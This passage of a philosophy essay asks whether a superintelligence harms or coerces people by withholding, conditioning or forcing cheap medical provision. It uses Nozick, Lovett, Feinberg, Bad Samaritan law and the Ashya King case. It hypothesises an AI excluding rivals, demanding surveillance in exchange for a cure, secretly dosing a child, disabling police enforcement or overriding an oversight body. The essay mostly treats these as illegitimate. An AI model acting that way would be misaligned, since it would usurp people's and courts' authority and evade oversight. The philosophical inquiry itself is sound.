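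A superintelligence that blocks its rivals is therefore closer to the owner of the water hole. Its position may be worse than his, because it made itself the only supplier, while he became the only one when the other water holes happened to dry up.

What it then owes depends on what its rivals would have supplied. Suppose another developer would have found Ana's cure in ten years. For those ten years, blocking that developer makes her no worse off. After that, she has a claim to the cure on the terms the developer would have offered. If competition would have made the tablets almost free, the superintelligence can't charge much for them or attach onerous conditions.

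Nozick reasons similarly about a man who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this leaves nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. As years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, and his right to keep it may weaken. For the same reason, Nozick suggests that a patent should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. He adds that people rarely try to reinvent something that already exists. A superintelligence could thus discourage its rivals without doing anything to them, since few scientists would spend ten years looking for a cure that it already had.

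It might also have a good reason to block them, for example if a second superintelligence would be dangerous. Nozick thinks that people who forbid others to do something risky must compensate them for the disadvantages that the prohibition causes. On this principle, the superintelligence would owe compensation even if the ban were justified, but it would owe it to the people it stopped from building a rival. It is less clear that Ana, who would only have been their customer, could claim any of it.

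### Threats and offers

Instead of refusing Ana the cure, the superintelligence might offer it on condition that she accepts certain rules, such as giving up driving and letting it monitor her home. Whether this is a threat or an offer depends, like harm, on the baseline we compare it with. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, whereas an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. In a 1969 essay, Nozick distinguished two baselines. The predicted baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat on either baseline.

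The same proposal can be an offer on the predicted baseline and a threat on the moral one. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, describes a passer-by who could easily save a drowning man but will do so only if the man promises to give him his life savings. If the man would otherwise have drowned, the proposal is an offer on the predicted baseline, because it would make him better off. If the passer-by owes him a rescue, it is a threat on the moral baseline, because it would leave him worse off than morality requires.

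When the predicted and moral baselines conflict, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient would prefer. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but the slave would prefer what morality requires, which is not to be beaten, so it is a threat. In another example, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also do something unpleasant. Morality may require the dealer to sell no drugs, but the addict would prefer the usual sale, so the predicted baseline applies and the new demand is a threat.

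Here are the results for "the cure, if you accept these rules":

| Ana's situation | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The superintelligence has never cured anyone and owes her nothing | Offer | Offer |
| It has never cured anyone but owes her the cure | Offer | Threat |
| It has always cured people freely but owes her nothing | Threat | Offer |
| It owes her partial treatment, which it will give her even if she rejects the rules | Offer | Offer |
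| It has never treated anyone and owes her partial treatment, but will give her nothing if she rejects the rules | Offer | Threat |

Ana would prefer whichever course gives her more treatment without the rules. So the proposal is a threat on Nozick's test if it is a threat on either baseline.

This seems harsh where the superintelligence has only been generous in the past. Zimmerman reports a similar objection from Harry Frankfurt, that a shopkeeper would be threatening his customers whenever he raised a price. Zimmerman says the new price is merely unattractive if they can get a better one elsewhere. But Ana may have nowhere else to go, and if she gave up her hospital place because the cures had always been free, the superintelligence probably owes her something.

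What someone is owed can also come with conditions. If the superintelligence tells Ana to take the tablets with food or to wait her turn, it isn't threatening her, because she has no claim to a cure that works on an empty stomach or to one ahead of sicker patients. But demanding that she give up her privacy in exchange for the cure would be a threat, unless the cure somehow requires it.

### Wertheimer's test and Zimmerman's objection

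In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that the recipient's rights determine whether a proposal is coercive. Garnett explains this view in *Coercion* (2018) with two of Wertheimer's cases. A private pharmacist sells a patient medicine she urgently needs for $50, a fair price. A corrupt public pharmacist, who should dispense the medicine free, demands a $50 bribe. Both patients have little choice but to pay. But only the second patient seems to be coerced, and only she could justifiably demand her money back, because she already had a right to the medicine.

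According to Kiener, Wertheimer's theory also requires that the victim be morally entitled to give in. Someone may be entitled to damage a car to save his arm, but not to kill a person to save his flowers. Ana can meet this requirement if the rules affect only her own life.

If Ana has a right to the cure, the superintelligence is like the corrupt pharmacist. Ana could agree to its rules, take the cure and then ignore the rules, because her agreement wouldn't bind her. If she has no right to the cure, she is like the private pharmacist's customer and has to follow the rules she agreed to.

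Step (2) of the argument from cheap provision gives people a right to almost anything the superintelligence could easily supply. Combined with the test, this implies that the superintelligence could hardly make a binding agreement with anyone. Suppose it designs a woman's kitchen in exchange for her grandmother's recipes. She had a right to the design anyway, so by the test it has coerced her, and she can keep both the design and the recipes. Few people would accept this, which is another reason to doubt that ease of supply creates rights.

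Rights-based tests also seem to miss some cases. Garnett describes a woman who is in love with a man and can't imagine a worthwhile life without him. He tells her he will leave unless she cuts ties with her religious community. She has no right to have him stay, but many people would say he coerces her. Garnett's solution is to distinguish two concepts of coercion. One refers to a kind of wrong and depends on rights. The other refers to something bad in a person's life, being subject to somebody else's will. If Garnett is right, Ana could have a complaint about living under the superintelligence's rules even if it owed her nothing.

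Zimmerman objects more fundamentally to defining coercion by rights. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether employers coerce workers who must accept low wages or starve, and both sides believe they are arguing about freedom. But if coercion depends on rights, they would first have to settle whether the employers are acting within their rights, and "at that point who would care?" he asks. Duty-based harm had the same problem, and on this view appealing to coercion is no better a way to show that the superintelligence owes Ana the cure.

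He also thinks the rights-based view gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. It explains that the slave owner has broken a prior obligation, but it should explain how his proposal makes the slave unfree.

On Zimmerman's alternative, an offer can be coercive, but only if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in some other feasible situation that she would strongly prefer. For example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. The owner of the island's other factory finds him on the beach and offers him an equally bad one. Both exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces him. Similarly, the passer-by who demands a drowning man's savings exploits him, and would also be coercing him if he had secretly taken the life jacket out of the man's boat beforehand.

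On this account, a superintelligence that will cure Ana only if she accepts its rules doesn't coerce her unless it prevents her from getting better terms, for example by stopping hospitals from making the cure. This is almost our distinction between the researcher and a superintelligence that excludes its rivals, and Zimmerman draws it without asking what anyone is owed. He says that someone who corners the market in penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces his infected customers. If he charges the same price after an accident destroys everyone else's penicillin, he only exploits them. Nozick would probably limit what the owner may charge after such an accident, as he does when the other water holes dry up, so there can be limits on a supplier's terms even without coercion.

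But Zimmerman probably cannot keep morality out entirely. He compares a prosecutor who brings a serious charge on strong evidence, and only later thinks of offering a plea bargain, with one who brings the charge on weak evidence to frighten the suspect into accepting a bargain. Only the second seems to coerce the suspect, and Zimmerman suggests that what matters is why each prosecutor brought the charge. If so, a superintelligence that excluded rivals purely for safety, and only later thought of imposing rules on Ana, might not be coercing her. But the prosecutors also differ in that only the first had good grounds for the charge. If that is what matters, we need to know whether the superintelligence was justified in excluding its rivals, which is a moral question.

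### Hale, Zwolinski and the refused kidney

The legal theorist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that coercion is everywhere in a market economy. Owners have a right to exclude other people from their property, the state backs that right with force, and the exclusion restricts what those people can do. On this view, the private pharmacist coerces her customer too, since the police would stop him from taking the medicine without paying. A superintelligence with a legal right to its tablets would also coerce Ana, regardless of what it owed her or what rules it asked her to follow.

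Matt Zwolinski's *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post summarizing his May 2026 journal article of the same name, objects that Hale's reasoning applies equally to people's bodies. The law also stops a dying patient from taking someone else's kidney, so by that reasoning a person who refuses to donate one would be coercing the patient. Zwolinski regards this as close to a refutation.

He is equally critical of the libertarian reply that voluntary exchange can't be coercive because it violates nobody's rights. That reply will persuade only people who already accept the libertarian account of rights, and it can't explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since neither is coercive on that account. Hale's view has the opposite fault, because if every property right coerces, calling an arrangement coercive no longer helps us pick out the ones worth criticizing.

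Zwolinski proposes that we identify coercion without appealing to morality and then ask how much it matters. It matters less when people have good alternatives, when their vital interests are safe and when power is dispersed. He thinks coercion is often worrying in a company town but often isn't in a competitive market with a decent safety net. By these standards, the coercion is very serious when a sole supplier makes Ana accept its rules or stay ill. If it imposed the same rules on someone at 90 in exchange for raising her to 95, her vital interests would not be at stake. The coercion of Ana would also matter less if a hospital offered her partial treatment without such rules.

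This is more useful than asking only whether a conditional offer is coercive. But the kidney case is a problem for Zwolinski as well. The patient's vital interests are at stake and he may have no alternative, so two of the three considerations count against the person who keeps her kidney. To explain why her refusal is still acceptable, Zwolinski seems to need her right to her own body, and his account would then rely partly on rights after all.

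A reader's comment below the post quotes the article as defining coercion as restrictions that human agents impose through institutionally backed power, and objects that a robber can coerce people without any institution behind him. A superintelligence that kept the cure in a vault nobody could open would also fall outside such a definition, because it would not need the police to keep people out.

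### Unequal power

Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, holds that coercion is wrong because it creates unequal power. A master has far more power over his slave than she has over him. Lovett thinks this inequality wrongs her even if the master is wise and benevolent, never uses violence and makes her better off than she would otherwise be.

In one of Lovett's cases, which is close to Ana's, someone has invented a cure for a fatal disease and will give it to a patient only if the patient beats up the inventor's rival. The inventor has given the patient an extra option, so the patient can hardly complain that the inventor has restricted his choices. But Lovett thinks the inventor does the same kind of wrong as a mugger, because he can now control what the patient does and the patient has no comparable control over him.

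Lovett uses "power" to mean the ability to affect what someone does, and he thinks an agent has more of it when using it involves less risk or sacrifice. A mugger whose gun is still in his pocket has limited power over the people he passes, because drawing it could get him arrested or shot. Once he has drawn it, he has already taken those risks, and giving another order adds little to them.

So the ease of supplying the cure matters after all, though for a different reason from the one in step (2). An agent that can grant or refuse Ana's cure without effort can change her behaviour just as easily. On Lovett's view, this gives her a complaint about the agent's power, whether or not it owes her the cure.

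The complaint would apply even to a generous supplier. Suppose the superintelligence cures everybody and has never asked for anything in return. It could still announce rules tomorrow, and most people would have to follow them. Lovett imagines a violent king who can execute his jester without any risk to himself. Lovett thinks the king wrongs the jester just by having this power, and that threatening the jester makes the wrong little or no worse. By the same reasoning, Ana would still have a complaint if the superintelligence dropped its conditions, although she would no longer have to live under its rules.

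People can waive their claim against unequal power, as students do when they choose to study with a professor. But Lovett says a valid waiver requires decent alternatives. Accepting the cure doesn't waive Ana's claim if her only alternative is to stay at 40, but it may if a hospital would bring her to 70. A second supplier can therefore matter a great deal to her even if its treatment is worse and she never uses it.

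At the end of his article, Lovett suggests that the state's power would be less objectionable if it were under outside control, for example by elected representatives, or if officials were strongly disposed not to misuse it, like a judge who cares deeply about justice. The second suggestion seems to favour a benevolent superintelligence, but it is hard to reconcile with what he says about the benevolent master. If the judge's good character makes her power less objectionable, the master's kindness should do the same for his. Perhaps the difference is that the judge also answers to the law, unlike the master, who answers to no one. In that case, a superintelligence that nobody could overrule would be more like the master, even if its motives were excellent.

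Lovett also holds that an agent doesn't wrong people by having power it can't avoid. A superintelligence may be unable to avoid being more capable than everyone else, but it doesn't have to be the only one that knows how to cure Ana. It could publish the formula so that any hospital could make the tablets. If unequal power is what we should object to, Ana might have a better claim to the formula than to a lifetime of free treatment, even if the hospitals charged her for the tablets.

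## When withholding would justify intervention, and against whom

If Ana has a right to the cure, or at least to its formula, that right is worth little unless somebody may enforce it. The last two steps of the argument from cheap provision are that harm justifies intervention, and that withholding almost any good therefore justifies it too. Neither step specifies whom the intervention would be against. It could be the people who control the superintelligence, the superintelligence itself, or someone who prevents it from helping another person, such as a parent who refuses treatment for a child.

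### What a harm principle leaves to be shown

According to Edwards, no plausible harm principle makes harm sufficient to justify coercion. A law that prevents harm must also comply with the rule of law, which excludes secret, vague and retroactive rules. It must respect basic rights such as privacy and come from a body with the authority to make it.

Mill's principle supports step (5) even less than this suggests. It requires the coercer's purpose to be preventing harm, and Edwards points out that a purpose can't by itself create a reason to act. On his reading, it only removes an objection, just as a driving licence removes an objection to someone's driving to Leeds without giving her a reason to go. Feinberg's principle is more useful for step (5), since it always counts preventing harm as a good reason for a criminal law. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, the principle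 also requires that the law would work, and that probably no other means would work as well without a greater sacrifice of other values.

Edwards also separates principles about harmful conduct from principles about preventing harm. English law forbids almost all unwelcome touching, although much of it is harmless. The ban may prevent harm, because people who felt free to give harmless shoves would sometimes misjudge one and hurt someone. The law is ruled out by a principle that lets the state prohibit only harmful conduct, but allowed by one that requires only that the law prevent harm.

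This difference matters a great deal to the argument from cheap provision. Ana's illness harms her on several accounts of harm, whoever is to blame for it. If forcing someone to hand over the tablets would cure her, doing so would satisfy a principle about preventing harm, even if withholding the tablets was harmless. We therefore need steps (1) to (4) only if the state may interfere with nothing but harmful conduct.

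Edwards sketches an argument for each kind of principle without defending either. The grievance argument, which supports a principle about harmful conduct, is that the state may impose a legal duty only if breaking it would give somebody a grievance, and nobody has a grievance about conduct that neither harms her nor risks harming her. The clumsiness argument supports a principle about prevention. It starts from the fact that the criminal law unintentionally hurts people. For example, a prisoner's family suffers with him, an accusation can ruin a defendant who is never convicted, and people give up innocent activities for fear of prosecution. On this argument, only preventing other harms could justify using the criminal law.

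A superintelligence might have much better tools. If it could change what one man does without affecting anyone else, the clumsiness argument would give it no reason to limit itself to preventing harm. The grievance argument wouldn't restrain it either, because that argument is about the state's right to make law and doesn't apply to private agents. So two reasons for a harm principle become weaker, or don't apply, when the coercer is most powerful. Restraint would then depend mostly on other limits, especially limits on who has the authority to interfere.

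### Compelling the people who control the supply

Suppose a firm runs the superintelligence and won't let it treat Ana. Feinberg thought the criminal law could apply to some failures to help. Patricia Smith's *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005) summarizes the fourth chapter of *Harm to Others* as holding that liability is legitimate when a random bystander could easily rescue a stranger in serious danger.

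Feinberg's argument relies on the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties, which Hunt explains and criticizes in *The Legitimacy and Limits of Punishing "Bad Samaritans"*. A perfect duty is owed to a particular person, who has a right to its performance, while an imperfect duty, such as a duty of charity, is owed to nobody in particular. A bystander has a perfect duty to the swimmer drowning in front of him. If two people are drowning and he can save only one, Feinberg holds that each has a right that he save as many as he can. Hunt replies that the swimmer the bystander can't save is then in much the same position as one of the many hungry people in distant countries. Feinberg grants those people no such right, so the line between rescue and charity starts to look arbitrary.

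A superintelligence makes the line even harder to draw. Charity seems to concern nobody in particular partly because a donor doesn't know who will eat the food she pays for. That reason would not apply to a system with every patient's name and medical history. But even if Feinberg's duty could extend to all of these patients, it would apply only to those in serious danger. It may well cover Ana at 40, but it doesn't cover someone at 90 whom the firm could raise to 95.

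Actual law requires less than Feinberg would allow. In *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act*, Kleinig (1986) explains that Anglo-American law punishes a failure to act only where a legal duty already exists. Courts first recognized duties such as a parent's to a child, then extended them to masters and apprentices, and later to people who had informally undertaken to help. But most European systems require any bystander to help someone in grave danger when they can do so easily.

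The Anglo-American rule can be shocking. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a man accused of talking another man into jumping into a deep trench of water had no duty to pull him out. Hunt describes five Florida teenagers who filmed Jamel Dunn as he drowned in 2017, laughed at him and never called for help. The state attorney's office said no Florida law required them to call.

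Vermont is one of a handful of American states with a Bad Samaritan law, which makes it an offence not to give easy help in an emergency. Someone who knows that another person faces grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance. The duty does not apply if helping would endanger the rescuer or interfere with important duties to others, or if somebody else is already helping. The maximum fine for a wilful violation is $100. *Against Samaritan Laws* (Melkevik, 2018) calls the laws in Vermont and Minnesota "toothless". In France and Germany, people can go to prison for failing to help.

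This statute would do little for Ana if it were applied to the firm. If a hospital is already giving her partial treatment, the firm could argue that somebody else is helping. If not, the firm could refuse, pay the $100 fine and keep the tablets. The statute would not penalize a refusal to raise someone from 90 to 95, because nobody at 90 faces grave physical harm.

A bigger fine would make mistaken convictions worse. The philosopher Heidi Malm, who has criticized these laws since her 1995 article *Liberalism, Bad Samaritan Law, and Legal Paternalism*, doubts that judges can estimate the burdens and risks of a rescue well enough, even though they make similar estimates all the time. A judge who underestimates them will convict somebody who had no duty to attempt the rescue. A light penalty limits that injustice, but it also suggests to people who really did ignore a drowning child that they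 did nothing very bad.

Malm's dilemma is serious for bystanders but much less so for firms. A drowning is over by the time anyone reaches court, but Ana is still ill, so a court can order the firm to supply the drug without punishing anyone. Governments already do something similar with compulsory licences. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government can let another manufacturer make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent, as long as the holder receives adequate payment. If officials misjudge how easily the firm could have supplied the drug, the firm is still paid and nobody gets a criminal record. But a licence won't help if the firm keeps the formula secret, so the government might also have to compel disclosure.

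Some philosophers would reject even a paid order. *Omissions, Acts, and the Duty to Rescue* defends the principle that nobody may appropriate people's bodies or property for the general good, and uses it to explain why individuals need not act unless they have a duty to. This is a good objection to making the firm work for the public whenever the public would benefit. It is weaker against Ana's claim if she has a right to the cure, because the order would then give her what the firm owes her. The strength of the objection in her case therefore depends on whether anyone owes her a rescue.

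Hunt also asks what gives the state the authority to demand help in this particular way, even from someone who ought to help. He suggests looking for a special relationship that would justify the demand. A stranger on a beach has no obvious relationship of this kind with a swimmer. The firm's position is different if it depends on the state to enforce its patent and guard its laboratory. The state is then already helping to keep the cure from Ana. It could begin by not enforcing the patent, which would require nothing of the firm.

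Compulsion also has to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions landlords who respond to minimum standards for rented homes by taking the homes off the market, which leaves fewer people with somewhere to live. A firm might likewise delete the cure to avoid supplying it. In Kleinig's example, a lifeguard who deserts his post or gets too drunk to swim has still omitted to attempt the rescue, even though he could no longer carry it out when someone was drowning. Deleting the cure wouldn't excuse the firm either. But a firm that stops looking for new cures resembles someone who decides not to become a lifeguard. An order that helps Ana could therefore leave the next patient with no cure to demand, which is another reason to pay the firm.

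### Compelling the superintelligence itself

Now suppose nobody controls the superintelligence and it refuses to treat Ana. Whether this wrongs her depends on whether it can owe anybody anything. When a vending machine keeps a customer's coins, the customer's complaint is against the company that runs it, because the machine can't understand the claim or act on it. That reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which by stipulation understands what people need and chooses what to do about it.

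Stricter conditions for having duties might exempt the superintelligence. Perhaps only a being that can feel guilt has duties, or only one that belongs to a community whose members hold one another to account. If so, step (2) doesn't apply to it, and any duty to treat Ana belongs to the people who built it. If they are all dead, her lack of treatment is bad luck, like losing a house to a flood. Her loss on the duty-based baseline is then zero, because no one has a duty to treat her.

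Even so, people may divert a flood without believing that the river has wronged anyone. If Ana's friends could copy the formula out of the superintelligence's files, doing so wouldn't violate a principle about preventing harm. They would have to respect the superintelligence's interests, if it has any, but they wouldn't first have to show that it had done something wrong.

If the superintelligence does have duties, they would be hard to enforce. A fine works only on an agent that wants money, and prison only on one that minds being confined. Switching the superintelligence off is a more serious threat, but it might mostly harm other people. In the earlier example, Ana was at 40 after the superintelligence's refusal and would have fallen to 10 without its food and electricity. Edwards worries that punishment hurts an offender's family and employer, and punishing the sole supplier of food would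 hurt everyone it feeds. Intervention could therefore be disproportionate even if the breach of duty were clear.

People could make enforcement easier by keeping the old hospitals and farms open. Switching off the superintelligence would then leave Ana with partial treatment, at 70 instead of 10. If the threat to switch it off were credible, people might never have to carry it out. Whether anyone can enforce a duty against a superintelligence may therefore depend less on how strong Ana's right is than on decisions other people made years before she fell ill.

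A right that nobody can enforce still lets her demand the cure and argue for it, and argument might persuade an agent that aims at her good. A benevolent superintelligence that withholds a nearly free cure presumably believes it has a reason to. She can ask for that reason and try to show that it is a bad one.

### Parents who refuse treatment for a child

A benevolent superintelligence would probably spend more time trying to supply goods than withholding them. Blocking another supplier also counts as withholding, so people who stop the superintelligence from supplying goods may be the ones who do harm. Parents who refuse treatment for a child are the most familiar example.

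The paediatrician and bioethicist Douglas Diekema proposed an influential test for these refusals in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004). He argues that the state shouldn't step in whenever parents fail to choose what would be best for their child. Parents regularly choose less than the best, for example by moving house for a job when their daughter would rather stay near her friends. Instead, Diekema looks for a threshold of harm. A refusal crosses it by putting the child at significant risk of serious harm, but he adds several conditions before the state may intervene:

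- The harm is imminent, and the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it.
- The treatment has proven efficacy, and its balance of benefits over burdens is much better than that of the parents' choice.
- No other option would prevent the harm while intruding less on the parents.
- The state could intervene in all similar cases, and most parents would agree that doing so was reasonable.

English judges apply a comparable test, which Baker (2014) sets out in *King (A Child), Re*. A public authority has no business interfering with parents unless their child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because the parents' care falls below what one could reasonably expect. Moral standards are thus a separate condition from harm, much as they are for Feinberg.

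The case concerned Ashya King, a five-year-old with a brain tumour. In July 2014 surgeons in Southampton removed it completely. His doctors then proposed chemotherapy and conventional radiotherapy of the whole brain and spine, and said that 70 to 80 per cent of patients like him survived for five years. His parents agreed that he needed chemotherapy and radiotherapy, but they wanted proton radiotherapy, which does less damage to surrounding tissue. England's health service did not fund it for this type of tumour. Its expert panel feared that travelling abroad would delay treatment, and doubted that protons would spare much tissue when the radiation had to cover the whole brain and spine.

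On 28 August the parents took Ashya out of the hospital without telling the staff and drove to Spain. He couldn't swallow safely and was fed through a tube, which the hospital said his parents hadn't been trained to use. The next day the city council went to the High Court, and a judge who had heard only its side made Ashya a ward of court and ordered his parents to take him to the nearest hospital. The police obtained a European arrest warrant, and Spanish police arrested the parents. Ashya spent several days alone in a hospital in Malaga.

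A week later Baker gave the parents permission to take him to Prague for proton therapy. By then they had a coherent treatment plan, a private aeroplane and enough money. Baker held that both kinds of radiotherapy were reasonable and that choosing between them was the parents' responsibility. He contrasted the case with that of parents who refuse an essential treatment such as a blood transfusion. But he also held that the council and the first judge had been right to act on what they knew on 29 August. Intervention was no longer justified under the same threshold a week later because the evidence and the parents' plan had changed.

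It would also have given a different result if medicine had been better. Imagine a disease from which only 25 per cent of untreated children recover. With invented figures, here is how the threshold might apply as treatment improves:

| Best treatment available | What the parents choose | Chance of survival lost | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harsh drug: 30% survive, most with brain damage | No treatment | 5 points | Tolerable |
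| Radiotherapy: 75% survive, some with lasting damage | No treatment | 50 points | Neglect |
| Radiotherapy: 75% survive, some with lasting damage | A newer radiotherapy with similar odds | None | Tolerable, as in the King case |
| A tablet: 99% survive, with no side effects | The newer radiotherapy | 24 points | Neglect |

In the last two rows, the parents make the same choice for a child with the same illness, but what would have been a reasonable decision becomes neglect because a tablet exists. This seems right, and it supports the idea that growing capacity changes what people owe one another. Few of us would excuse parents for preferring radiotherapy if they could have given their son the tablet and he died.

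Refusing the tablet is neglect mainly because the tablet is safe and effective. Its low cost matters less. Parents can't neglect a child by failing to buy what they can't afford, and Baker's order recorded evidence that the Kings had the funds. A free tablet removes that excuse, but refusing the harsh drug in the top row would still have been tolerable if that drug had been free.

Parents might also doubt the tablet because only a superintelligence understands how it works. Diekema's condition of proven efficacy supports this doubt at first. The first parents who hear of the tablet could reasonably wait, even if the superintelligence is certain it will work. After ten thousand children have taken it and 9,900 have survived, people can see for themselves that it works, and refusing becomes much harder to defend.

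The threshold also protects parents from step (2). If a girl is at 90 and her parents refuse a treatment that would improve her memory and bring her to 95, she is not at risk of serious harm. This protection may weaken over time, because the condition about what most parents would agree to depends on what most parents do. Once an ordinary memory had become a disability, as in the earlier case of perfect recall, the public might regard her parents as we now regard parents who don't teach their children to read.

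None of this yet allows the superintelligence to treat a child against his parents' wishes. Diekema's threshold is a test for when the state should intervene. In the King case, nobody suggested that the hospital could seize Ashya because it had a good treatment to offer.

Proportionality is another reason for caution. Baker observed that separating Ashya from his parents was not in his interests. Suppose that removing a child from home for treatment lowers the child's welfare by 10. A boy with Ana's illness whose treatment raises his welfare from 40 to 90 still gains 40 overall, but a girl whose treatment raises hers from 90 to 95 loses 5. This is true even though the treatment costs nothing to supply, because the main harm comes from the coercion.

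A superintelligence might also reduce the harm of intervening. It could slip the treatment into the girl's milk without frightening or removing her, so that she gains the full 5. Most people will find this worse than an honest visit from a social worker, because it deceives her parents and takes away a decision that was theirs to make. The deception is no better for being effortless. The objection has to be that the superintelligence lacks the authority to decide, since no remaining harm is large enough to explain what is wrong.

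Emergencies may be an exception. If a boy is bleeding to death and no judge can hear the case in time, a doctor may give him blood over his parents' protests, and a superintelligence should arguably be allowed to do the same. It should then explain itself to a court, as the doctor would. But few refusals are this urgent. In Ashya's case, the council obtained an order the day after he disappeared.

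### A government that bans the treatment

Suppose Ana wants the cure and the superintelligence would give it to her, but her government has banned it. She stays at 40 when she could have been at 90. Since she is an adult, the government can't rely on the reasons that let it override parents. On Mill's principle, her own good is not enough to justify coercing her, so a ban meant only to protect her from a foolish choice is illegitimate.

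A ban might have a better purpose. The cure could leave patients carrying an infection that is dangerous to others, or the government could fear that once everybody depended on one supplier, nobody could resist its demands. We have stipulated that this superintelligence is benevolent, but the government would have to find that out.

As with the tablet and the doubtful parents, whether a ban is justified depends on the evidence. A government that forbids an untested drug is doing its job. If it still forbids the drug after ten years in which patients abroad have recovered and infected nobody, it is causing illness for no good reason. On the duty-based baseline, it harms Ana by 50 if it owes her the freedom to accept the cure, and it owes her that freedom even if neither it nor the superintelligence owed her the cure. Her complaint against the government is easier to establish than her complaint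 against the firm, because she is asking the government only to stop forbidding the cure.

Her consent also makes the case for intervening stronger than it would be for a child. But a child's parents are subject to a court, and there may be no court above the government. The ban is wrong under Mill's principle, which doesn't settle who may lift it. Others don't gain the right to govern because a government imposed a wrongful ban, just as neighbours don't gain the right to run a building because the landlord illegally locked out a tenant.

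The superintelligence's possible responses range from mild to drastic. It could treat Ana in a country where the cure is legal, as the Kings found treatment in Prague, or publish the formula. It could smuggle tablets to her, disable the computers that the police use to enforce the ban, or replace the government with one that has different views on medicine. Ana's right to accept the cure is a good reason for treating her abroad and perhaps for smuggling. By itself, it is a very poor reason for replacing the government, because the government also runs the schools and courts, and millions of other people have a claim on it. Feinberg's requirement that no equally effective means do less damage to other values would rule out replacing it as long as any milder step worked.

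The hardest case is a ban that the superintelligence can't get around, imposed by an elected government with wide support, under which ten thousand people die every year. Some will think so many deaths justify disabling enforcement of this one law. Others will think citizens are entitled to make even this mistake collectively, although that is hard to justify to the minority who voted against the ban and are dying because of it. Both sides can agree that the tablets cost nothing, so the ease of supplying the cure doesn't help to settle the dispute.

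### Who sets the baseline

In all these cases, someone has to decide what people are owed before anyone can say who has harmed whom. If the superintelligence decides, and sets a child's entitlement at 90, then parents who accept a treatment that brings him to 70 have harmed him by 20, and it may have grounds to intervene. If it sets the entitlement at 95, it may also have grounds to intervene against parents whose children are at 90. It could also set its own duties at zero, so that it never counts as harming anyone by refusing to help. A principle meant to restrain the powerful would then restrain everyone except the superintelligence.

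This is the most serious objection to combining a duty-based baseline with steps (5) and (6), and it applies even if the superintelligence is honest. A benevolent agent with a mistaken view of what children are owed would interfere while sincerely believing, each time, that it was preventing harm. Tahzib regards the harm principle as shorthand for a prior theory of rights and duties. If he is right, telling an agent to intervene only against harm means telling it to act on its own theory.

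A non-moralized baseline, such as the counterfactual one, would remove part of the problem, because the superintelligence couldn't create a harm merely by announcing a more generous entitlement. But it might still be the only one able to predict how a child would have fared with another treatment, so people would have to rely on its estimate of the loss. And because the counterfactual baseline counts so many losses as harms, the superintelligence would have more occasions to intervene.

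A better reply is to let an independent body set the baseline. The King case shows how this can work. The hospital gave evidence about treatment but didn't decide what was reasonable. The council applied for the orders, Ashya had a guardian to represent him, and his parents had lawyers before the final decision. The government offered to send an independent oncologist to examine him, but his parents declined. When the hospital's lawyers asked Baker to wait until the Prague oncology unit had confirmed it would take Ashya, he refused. The first order, which the court made without hearing the parents, lasted in its original form for only a week.

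An independent body could announce in advance, as the rule of law requires, what parents, firms, governments and the superintelligence must provide. It could also check some of the superintelligence's claims without understanding its science, for example by counting how many of the ten thousand children survived. Other claims would be much harder to check, such as a prediction that one particular boy will be among the quarter of patients whom radiotherapy fails to save.

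A court isn't very independent of a superintelligence that provides its evidence, its electricity and the medicine that keeps its judges alive. A national court may also be too close to its government to judge that government's ban fairly. The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints against states, but it relies on those states to carry out its judgments. A superintelligence could offer to enforce such judgments. That would be better than having it judge the case, provided it also obeyed judgments it disagreed with.

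Making the body independent also doesn't correct a bad standard. If the body decided that people are owed everything that anyone could easily supply, parents who refused the memory treatment would count as doing harm, and the body could authorize the superintelligence to override all of them. The narrower standard of serious need would still require a justification other than its adoption by a court.

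Finally, the body will sometimes be wrong when the superintelligence is right. Suppose the body hears a hundred disputes about children in a year and mistakenly sides with the parents in two of them. Two children may die whom the superintelligence could have saved with a tablet. If the superintelligence acts only when the body agrees, it has to accept these deaths, and a benevolent agent would feel strong pressure to make an exception. But if it may act whenever it is sure, the body is merely an adviser, and nobody can stop the superintelligence when it is sure but mistaken. We accept similar errors when courts acquit guilty people because the police can't prove what they know. Such errors are much harder to accept when the victim is a sick child, so an emergency power to act first and answer to the body afterwards would be worth having, provided the body could take that power away.

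## Refusing provision and the claim to run one's own life

Even if a court decides that Ana has a right to the cure, she might not want it. Perhaps she distrusts the superintelligence, or would rather live with an illness she understands than take a treatment she doesn't. Her right to the cure doesn't permit anyone to treat her against her will, just as a driving instructor who owes a woman ten lessons she has paid for may not force her to take them.

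People can normally waive what others owe them. If Ana waives her claim, the superintelligence no longer has a duty to cure her. She would then be at 40 even if it fulfilled all its duties, so her loss on the duty-based baseline is zero. The duty-based baseline is clearly better here, because on the counterfactual baseline she still loses 50, which implies that a supplier that respects her refusal harms her as much as one that turns down her request.

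Jonas's formula does worse if the superintelligence ignores Ana's refusal and cures her while she sleeps. Her welfare would have been 40 if it had done its duty and left her alone, and it is now 90, so the formula implies that the superintelligence wronged her without harming her. Mill's principle forbids coercing Ana for her own good, so the treatment is illegitimate, but if the state may interfere only with harmful conduct, the state couldn't stop it. We can avoid this result by letting the state prevent some wrongs that aren't harms, or by counting the loss of control over one's life as a loss of welfare, in which case the figure of 90 is too high.

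### Feinberg on consent

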